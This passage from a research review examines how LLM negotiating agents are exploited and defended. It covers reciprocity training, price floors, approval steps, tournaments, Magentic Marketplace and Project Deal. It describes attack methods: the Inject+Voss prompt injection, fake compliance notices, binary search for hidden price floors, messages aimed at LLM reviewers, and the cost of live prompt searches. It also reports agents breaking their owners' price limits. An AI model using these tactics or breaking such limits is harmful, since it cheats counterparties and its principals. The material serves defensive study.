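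The rules also made the targets' average surplus positive in the processor rental and the provision-point game. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any session. Wang and colleagues had used that threshold to select the transcripts, so a session in which the attacker earned 24 would count as a successful defense.

All these results come from the original attacker, which was never trained against the rules. Wang and colleagues mention re-optimised attackers only in their closing remarks. They report preliminary evidence that the hardened targets still do well against these attackers in most settings, and say that a minority of cases need further rounds of attack and repair. They don't give numbers or name the cases that failed. Until those figures appear, what happened in Go is a reason to treat the rules only as a repair for known attacks.

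The tests also leave out ordinary counterparties. An agent that has just read a list of its worst mistakes might turn down honest buyers who are in a hurry, and a comparison against the attacker alone would not reveal this.

### Training an agent to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues instead trained an agent to treat its counterparty well when treated well and badly when treated badly, so that a counterparty trained against it would not benefit from exploiting it. They used Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* and tested on small neural networks.

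An action's advantage for a player is how much more the player can expect to earn after that action than it would earn on average from the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. If A_t is the agent's own advantage in round t and B_t is what the same round's actions are worth to the other player, measured the same way, the update for round t is weighted by

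A_t + β · γ · B_t · (γ^(t−1) · A_1 + … + γ · A_(t−1))

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent did in earlier rounds. Because γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more. The number β sets how strongly the second term affects training.

If the agent has done well so far, the bracket is positive and the update favours actions that help the other player. The sign flips if the agent has done badly, and the same term then favours actions that hurt the other player. The derivation assumes that the other player tends to choose whatever gives it the highest return, so an agent that rewards good treatment can expect to receive more of it.

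Trust-and-Split, the coin game in which a learner deceived GPT-OSS-120B, provides an example. Suppose the other player has the winning hand and claims all ten coins. If the agent also claims all ten, each gets five. If the agent claims nothing, it gets 5 fewer points than under that split and the other player gets 50 more. Training measured points in hundreds, so take the advantages to be −0.05 for the agent and 0.5 for the other player. Piche and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 0.96 in this game. If the agent had advantages of 0.2 in each of the two previous rounds, the bracket is 0.376 and the second term is 0.36. The total weight is 0.31, so the update makes the agent more likely to give up the coins. If the two earlier advantages were −0.2 each, the total weight is −0.41 and the update makes the agent less likely to give them up. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use −0.05 and discourage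 the concession in both cases.

When β was zero, the agents became greedy in every run. If β is too large, an agent can increase the second term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably kept the agents from becoming greedy.

Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which is easy to arrange when a trainer simulates both sides. The finished agent receives only its own hand, the messages and the results of earlier rounds. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two players by adding one such term for each other player.

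### A learner against the reciprocating agent

Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agent and trained a new learner against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The learner could not exploit the agent and, on average over eight runs, learned to cooperate instead.

Cooperation was the learner's best response because of the payoffs. When the learner holds the losing hand, a successful lie earns it 10 points instead of 0. But both players see the hands and claims before the next round, and the agent can respond by claiming all the coins. In that round alone, the learner then averages 27.5 points instead of the 50 it would get under honest cooperation, a loss of 22.5.

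The greedy agents from self-play exploited the agent slightly. It averaged 26.2 points to their 30.0, when it could have secured 27.5 by always claiming everything. It also sometimes took advantage of unconditionally cooperative agents, averaging 44.9 points to their 37.1.

The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down and the model began writing malformed text. The learner in the attack was also a small model, and they did not try a prompt search with a stronger model. They describe their evidence as empirical and offer no worst-case guarantee.

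Written instructions worked less well than the training. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. This worked in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two moves and does better in any single round by betraying the other. But it didn't produce reliable cooperation in Trust-and-Split or in a game of dividing items without messages, where the model must judge for itself what counts as cooperation.

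### What a one-off sale lacks

Reciprocity works in Trust-and-Split because the same two players meet for ten rounds and see after each one what the other did. An agent in a one-off sale has no later round in which to punish the other side. If the sale counts as a single round, the sum in the formula's bracket is empty, so the second term is zero and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in the coin game, a learner that knew which round was the last could lie in it without being punished.

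In most sales, the agent also doesn't find out whether the other side lied. A seller that rents out the processor for 43 never learns whether the buyer valued it at 80 or 45, so it can't tell an exploiter from a customer with a small budget, even if the same buyer comes back every week.

A supplier and a customer that renew a contract every month resemble the game more closely, if the customer can't return under a new name and some facts, such as the quantities it actually used, become known later. None of these studies tested that case.

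### An agent that keeps learning

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) show in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that updating an agent after every session, so that a counterparty has no fixed target to train against, can make exploitation worse. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how the other player learns.

Two copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, played repeated games against each other. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after each episode of 20 rounds to earn more in the next. The other, the shaper, received a running count of past results in its instructions. It updated its weights only after five consecutive episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed the other player from one episode to the next.

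When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up betraying each other and each earned 1 point per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 per round, close to the maximum, and the ordinary learner earned 0.10. The learner could have guaranteed at least 1 by always betraying. The shaper kept its rate of cooperation just high enough for the learner to go on cooperating, then slowly reduced it. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which neither player should gain an edge, the shaper won 0.99 per round out of a possible 1.

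The shaper did not need access to the learner's weights or training method. If an agent learns from its conversations with strangers, those strangers have some influence over its later behavior. Freezing the agent prevents this, though a frozen agent has other weaknesses.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In a game where two hunters do best by cooperating but are tempted by a smaller, safe prize, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points. When a shaper played a learner, both averaged 3.96. The experiments are far from bargaining, since the model was small and each move was a single word-like token with no conversation.

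### Training against varied opponents

Another common proposal is to train the agent against many different counterparties before freezing it. The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go are one version of this, and they gave only partial protection.

Piche and colleagues tested a milder version, in which their agent played half of its games against stored earlier copies of itself instead of its current version. In the item-division game without messages, this raised the average reward from 82.7 to 111.4. Without the older copies, the agents settled on claiming everything, which earns 82.5. In Trust-and-Split, the older copies made no clear difference. When the researchers kept the older copies but removed the second term from the update, the agents became greedy again in all three games, so varied opponents alone did not teach reciprocity. These figures come from agents playing copies of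 themselves, not from attacks.

The work on rational attackers comes closer to the required test. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that agents trained against self-interested attackers scored well when they were frozen and tested against newly trained attackers of the same kind. The games were simple, and it is not yet clear whether the approach carries over to language models.

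### Price floors

An owner can also enforce limits in ordinary software outside the model. In the processor rental, a program could check every price before the agent's acceptance takes effect and reject anything below 40. The counterparty's messages reach the model but not the check, so persuasion can't change the limit. The limit holds however much the counterparty is retrained, as long as the check covers everything the agent can agree to.

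The benefit of this in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have depended on the model. The table assumes that every session of the rental game ended in a deal, so the seller's surplus is 40 minus the buyer's.

| Seller's model | Seller's surplus before the search | Seller's surplus after the search | Share of the fall that a floor at cost would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.90 | −20.26 | 65% |
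| Qwen3-32B | 14.35 | −8.75 | 38% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.45 | −8.50 | 35% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.20 | −5.25 | 26% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.32 | −0.50 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.15 | 3.25 | 0% |

These shares are slightly too low if some sales were below cost and others above it. Still, the floor helps most with the models that are easiest to exploit. It does almost nothing for GPT-5.2, which lost about 19 units per rental while staying above cost on average.

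Liu and colleagues trained a buyer while software blocked every sale below cost, and the buyer still learned to take most of the surplus. Similarly, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early ended one attack, but a new attacker then found the ring attack.

The check must cover every term of the deal. Suppose a buyer offers 45, which passes the check for a one-day rental, and persuades the model in conversation to include two more days. If the company honours that promise, it rents the processor for 15 a day. To prevent this, the owner can make only the fields in the formal offer binding and have the software compute the cost from all of them.

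If the model accepts any price that the software allows, a buyer who can keep making offers can also work out the floor. By halving the remaining range each time, the buyer needs only about seven offers to find a floor between 0 and 100 to the nearest unit. The owner can make this harder by keeping the floor out of the model's instructions, limiting the number of offers, and wording the software's refusals like the model's own.

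A seller who wants more than the cost can set the agent's floor higher. The refusal is credible because the agent is software, and with a floor of 60 it will turn down 59 however the buyer phrases the request. But the seller then faces the same trade-off as with a posted price, since a higher floor earns more per sale but loses some buyers.

Moving the whole pricing decision into software would stop buyers from talking the price down, but buyers could still learn to wait if the software lowered its price on a predictable schedule, as the conceding seller did.

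### Approval steps

An approval step requires a person or a second program to confirm a deal before it becomes binding. Unlike a fixed floor, a reviewer can consider the current market price, the buyer's history or an unusual contract term. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested an approval step, so the case for it is inferred from how their attacks worked.

A reviewer who compares the terms with recent sales would probably catch the worst deals. They would have no reason to approve a deal in which GPT-OSS-120B had agreed to rent out a processor for 20 when it costs 40 to provide. A reviewer is less likely to notice a run of deals at 43, because each looks like an ordinary sale to a customer who bargained hard. To notice the pattern, they would have to look at the average price over many sales to the same buyer.

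What the reviewer reads also matters. Much of the attacker's success in the prompt-search experiment came from false notices, such as a message claiming to come from a marketplace's compliance office. If the reviewer is a language model that reads the whole conversation, the counterparty can aim messages at it too. Showing the reviewer only the formal terms and independent price data prevents this.

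A re-optimised attacker would train against the agent and the reviewer together. Suppose the owner sends every rental below 50 to a person and approves the rest automatically. A buyer with a value of 80 who discovers the threshold will settle at 50 and keep 30 of the 40 units, without a person seeing the deal. Varying the threshold or reviewing some deals at random would make the threshold harder to find, but would delay honest customers.

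Human review slows down a trainer who needs several thousand completed negotiations, because each deal has to wait for a person. But the delay does little against someone who can train on a private copy of the agent and use the live sessions only to learn what the reviewer will accept.

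## Tournaments, test marketplaces and deployed bargaining agents

The attackers in the defence experiments could train against their targets without limit. Most other studies of negotiating agents put many agents in a tournament or simulated market, where none trains against a particular opponent. These studies show how often fixed agents make bad deals when no opponent is trying to exploit them, and they reveal habits that a trained counterparty could exploit.

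### What a tournament ranking measures

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied nine language model variants that negotiated over how to divide a set of items the sides valued differently. The pool also included agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that followed simple rules. The researchers treated the choice of agent as a game in which each owner picks an agent and receives that agent's payoff. They estimated the payoffs from the results and looked for equilibrium mixtures of agents.

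One of their measures is regret. In this kind of analysis, it usually means how much less an agent earns against the equilibrium mixture than the mixture earns against itself. If m is the mixture, s is the agent, and u(s, m) is what s earns on average against m, then

regret(s) = u(m, m) − u(s, m)

In the equilibrium of the earlier example, where two parties divide 100, 40% of agents stubbornly demanded 70, the rest were flexible, and both types averaged 42. Suppose a soft agent gets 30 from stubborn agents and only 40 from flexible ones. It averages 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36, so its regret is 42 − 36 = 6.

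OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable models in the analysis and best balanced the two sides' total gain with fairness. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models. More detailed strategic advice in the instructions reduced the models' obvious mistakes.

The ranking depends on which strategies are in the pool. If some message would make the soft agent accept 5, but no agent in the pool sends it, the soft agent's regret is still 6. The result for OpenAI's models also doesn't extend to all of them, since GPT-OSS-120B was one of the easiest targets in prompt search. Tough's success is more informative, because it shows that even a strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponent could exploit some models.

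Tournaments can test conditions that the attack experiments leave out. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 edition of a long-running contest for negotiating programs, which focused on negotiations over several deals and on agents that bargain with several partners at once in a supply chain. An agent with several partners has an outside option better than zero because it may get a deal elsewhere, whereas the targets of the prompt searches had no other partner.

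### A competition among prompt writers

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people did by hand roughly what a prompt search does automatically. The researchers recruited 253 participants from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Participants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, running their agents against each other and rewriting the instructions. A trial round then tested the agents on a case the participants hadn't seen, the sale of a used table. Participants had five days to revise their instructions for the final, practising on the lamp sale and a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition produced about 120,000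 negotiations.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. When the other agent later proposed worse terms than the ones it had revealed, the attacker asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. The participant named the strategy Inject+Voss.

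The opponents had many different instructions but ran on the same model, so the success of Inject+Voss suggests that a trainer who knows which model an agent runs on may not need to know its instructions. The competition did not test whether the same commands would work on another company's model.

Inject+Voss did not win the competition. The organisers also scored agents on the total value their deals created, how quickly they reached agreement, and how the other side rated the negotiation. Inject+Voss was in the bottom 4% on those ratings. A buyer in a one-off sale would have little reason to care about them.

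The overall winner planned at length before bargaining, and its instructions included safeguards to stop other agents from reading its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Its opponents had not trained against it, so these results don't show that the safeguards would work against an opponent that had.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals but got less from each one in the cases with several issues, while dominant agents got more from each deal they closed. The statistical model included only these two traits, so other differences between the instructions could explain part of this pattern, which resembles the trade-off between better terms and more deals from the theory section.

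### Bad deals without an attacker

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) measured how often ordinary agents exceed the limits their owners set. The study paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated for each product, and the buyer knew its budget. Each pair negotiated over every product at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, for up to 30 rounds each time. This comes to 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations.

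At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so agents that followed their instructions should have walked away. The table gives the overall rates in per cent.

| Model | Purchases above budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
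| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Every model broke both limits at least occasionally, although no buyer exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Nobody had trained against these agents, and Zhu and colleagues avoided extensive tuning of the instructions, so the violation rates are a baseline for ordinary counterparties. A low rate is only weak evidence that an agent would resist a counterparty trained against it, because GPT-OSS-120B also got near-even splits in ultimatum bargaining until prompt search found a way to exploit it.

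Some buyers with large budgets made a different mistake and paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. Buyers with more money also bargained less even when they did not overpay. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts. A seller trained against such buyers would probably learn to ask about the budget early.

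A stronger model can take advantage of a weaker one without being trained to do so. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from sellers running on GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen models, it paid 7% to 14% less than when it bought from a copy of itself. When the weaker models did the buying, they paid DeepSeek-R1 only 1% to 2% more. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was above $1.2 million in every pairing, so the most expensive products dominate the figures.

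A 14% lower price can reduce the seller's profit by much more than 14%. In the processor rental, a 14% cut would lower the price from 60 to 51.6 and the seller's surplus from 20 to 11.6, a 42% drop.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* shows the same tendency in more than 5,000 games among over 30 models. More capable agents created more total value and also took more surplus from weaker opponents. Giving a model more reasoning time did not reliably help it bargain. An owner who compares agents only by their results against equals may therefore underestimate the losses against a stronger counterparty, even one that has never met the agent.

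### A market in which the first offer usually wins

Competition should limit how much a seller can take from a buyer, but only if the buyer compares offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask the businesses' agents questions, and receive offers from them. A customer commits to an offer only by paying.

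The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as live music at a restaurant, and gets no value from an order that is missing even one of them. A suitable order is worth twice the average price of the items. If that average is $10, a suitable order at $8 leaves the customer $12 ahead, and an unsuitable one at the same price loses the customer $8.

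The customers' agents strongly preferred the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and market. In many of these combinations, they almost never chose the third offer. In one market, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

A related test of search rankings used three identical businesses, so only their order differed. If the offers in the proposal test were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. The habit would still hurt the customer in a market where offers differ, because the agent could find a better offer only by waiting for the others. A seller that learns from its sales could discover this weakness without using persuasion, by noticing that faster replies bring more orders.

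When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

The researchers also wrote deceptive descriptions for some businesses, including fake awards, invented customer reviews, warnings that rivals' food was unsafe, and two kinds of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them, and GPT-4.1 was also fairly resistant. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model to send every payment to the dishonest business.

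Bansal and colleagues wrote the deceptions by hand and did not revise them after seeing which models resisted. Neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier transactions. Sonnet 4.5's result therefore applies only to these deceptions. The researchers suggest adding repeated interaction and coordinated attacks in later work.

### Trading employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week experiment in December 2025 in which agents running on Claude models bought and sold real goods for 69 of the company's employees. The agents traded in a marketplace on Slack, an office messaging service. Another Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each participant started with $100. Once trading began, nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

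The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods. The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

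The participants did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that their agent gets worse prices on their own belongings, a company may also fail to notice that a trained counterparty is taking a larger share.

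Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less. This doesn't conflict with the prompt-search results, because each participant's instructions were a single untested guess.

None of the agents practised against another agent before trading, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The company also says the lack of human approval does not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

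### Agents in commercial use

Companies have begun to use automated negotiators. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart adopted a platform from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly handle one by one. They also cite a 2023 news report of AI agents negotiating a legal contract with each other. Zhu and colleagues mention a bargaining agent for sellers on online flea markets.

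These examples show that automated negotiation is in use but provide little evidence of how easily someone could exploit it. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report what price limits Walmart's agent has, whether a person approves its contracts, or how often its model changes. Suppliers also have much less to manipulate on a platform that only lets them choose among prepared options than on one that reads free text.

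The creator of Inject+Voss told the competition's organisers about working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations, which gives a small indication of what people in the industry know. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems, but offer no direct evidence.

Successful exploitation might stay hidden, because a buyer who has found a profitable tactic has no reason to publish it and the seller may see only a customer who bargains well. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has trained against a commercial agent.

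### Practice in the laboratory and in use

In experiments, a trainer can start as many sessions as its budget allows. In real use, the number depends on which side the trainer is on. A supplier whose contracts renew annually gets one session per contract each year. A customer of an online shop can start many conversations, although too many may attract attention.

A large online seller could train against shopping assistants much more easily if its customers use the same few. Each customer gives the seller another session with one of those assistants, without the need for false accounts. A shop with 1,000 such customers a day could collect 7,000 sessions in a week, enough for a small reinforcement-learning run. No study has tested this in a real market. Anthropic raises a related concern, that businesses may start to optimise directly for the attention of AI agents.

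Experiments also reset the target to the same starting point for every session. In a real market, stock, competing bids and market prices change between sessions, and the target may remember a returning customer. In the employees' marketplace, several agents could bid for one item, and competition pushed the price of a lab-grown ruby above the $60 its seller first asked. A trainer who repeated an opening message there might get a different result for reasons unrelated to the message.

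A counterparty gets nearly as good feedback from a deployed agent as it would in the laboratory. A buyer knows what the goods are worth to it and what price it got, so it can calculate its own surplus exactly. In a market like Microsoft's, a buyer can test tactics without buying anything, by collecting offers and recording the prices. In the employees' marketplace, agreements were final, so each test would have cost money.

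Commercial agents may change more often than experimental targets, because their owners can rewrite the instructions or switch to a newer model at any time. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model when the agents traded in December 2025, but not when the company published the results in April 2026. The Go experiments suggest that even a small change can stop a particular attack, though a new search may find another.

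Identity checks limit how much someone can practise against a bargaining agent only if that person can't easily return under other identities. A company that buys from known suppliers can recognise them by their contracts. In Microsoft's simulated market, an agent registers with just a name and a description. Google's payment protocol for agents uses cryptographically signed authorisations, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a way to handle payments that agents initiate. These signatures don't stop someone from requesting 100 quotes without buying anything.

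A trainer who practises on a stand-in for the target risks learning tactics that don't transfer. But if the target runs on a model that anyone can rent, the trainer can practise on that model and guess the target's instructions. Participants in the prompt-writing competition did something close to this when they practised on GPT-4o-mini, the model their later opponents used. Participants' instructions had little effect in the employees' marketplace, which hints that a wrong guess might not matter much, but the effect could be larger with other models. Liu and colleagues' seller, for instance, gave up much less when it was instructed to refuse nearly every offer.

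### How many live sessions a search would need

The prompt search described earlier tries about 60 sets of instructions. The number of live sessions it needs depends on how much the target's behaviour varies. Let s be the standard deviation of the buyer's surplus across sessions with the same instructions, and let d be the difference in average surplus that the trainer wants to detect between two sets. For the better set to come out ahead about 95% of the time, each needs roughly

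n = 2 · (1.64 · s / d)²

sessions. In the processor rental, there are 40 units of surplus to divide, and the table assumes that the trainer wants to detect a difference of 10. The last column assumes that the trainer has already searched on a stand-in and tests only the best five sets of instructions on the real agent.

| Target's behaviour | Standard deviation | Live sessions per set | 60 sets | Best five sets |
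|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to almost the same price every time | 5 | 2 | 120 | 10 |
| Varies moderately | 10 | 6 | 360 | 30 |
| Sometimes refuses and sometimes accepts a very bad deal | 29 | 46 | 2,760 | 230 |

The first two standard deviations are assumptions. The third is the standard deviation of 13 sessions with a surplus of 60 and seven with a surplus of zero, the pattern inferred earlier for GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining. The totals are rough. A search that keeps the best four sets in each round may need fewer sessions, because it doesn't have to rank every pair correctly, but picking the single best of many similar sets takes more.

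Vaccaro and colleagues set a stricter standard. They used preliminary-round results to simulate competitions of different sizes and found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same agent to win at least 95% of the time. By that standard, 60 sets would need 6,000 to 12,000 sessions, and five finalists 500 to 1,000. A trainer who only wants a better price doesn't need to be that certain of having the best set.

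If a buyer held ten sessions a day, 30 sessions would take three days, 360 just over a month, and 2,760 about nine months. Reinforcement learning with 7,000 sessions would take almost two years, and the owner would probably have changed the agent by then. Spreading those sessions over 20 accounts would cut the time to 35 days.

Finding a strategy that exploits a predictable agent takes fewer sessions because each session gives the trainer a more reliable score. The organisers of the prompt-writing competition set GPT-4o-mini to a low level of randomness partly because it then followed its instructions more closely. An agent's owner might choose a similar setting for the same reason and unintentionally make the agent easier to train against. Adding randomness would slow the trainer's search, but it would also make the agent less consistent with honest customers, and an agent that sometimes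 agrees to a bad price would lose money even if no one was training against it.

A buyer who rents processors regularly could quickly recover the cost of even a live search. If each practice session cost 2 units in time and computing and ended without a purchase, 360 sessions would cost 720 units. The search against GPT-5.2 in the rental game raised the buyer's average surplus by 18.9 units per session. With the same gain, the buyer would recover the 720 units after 39 rentals, provided the agent hadn't changed in the meantime.
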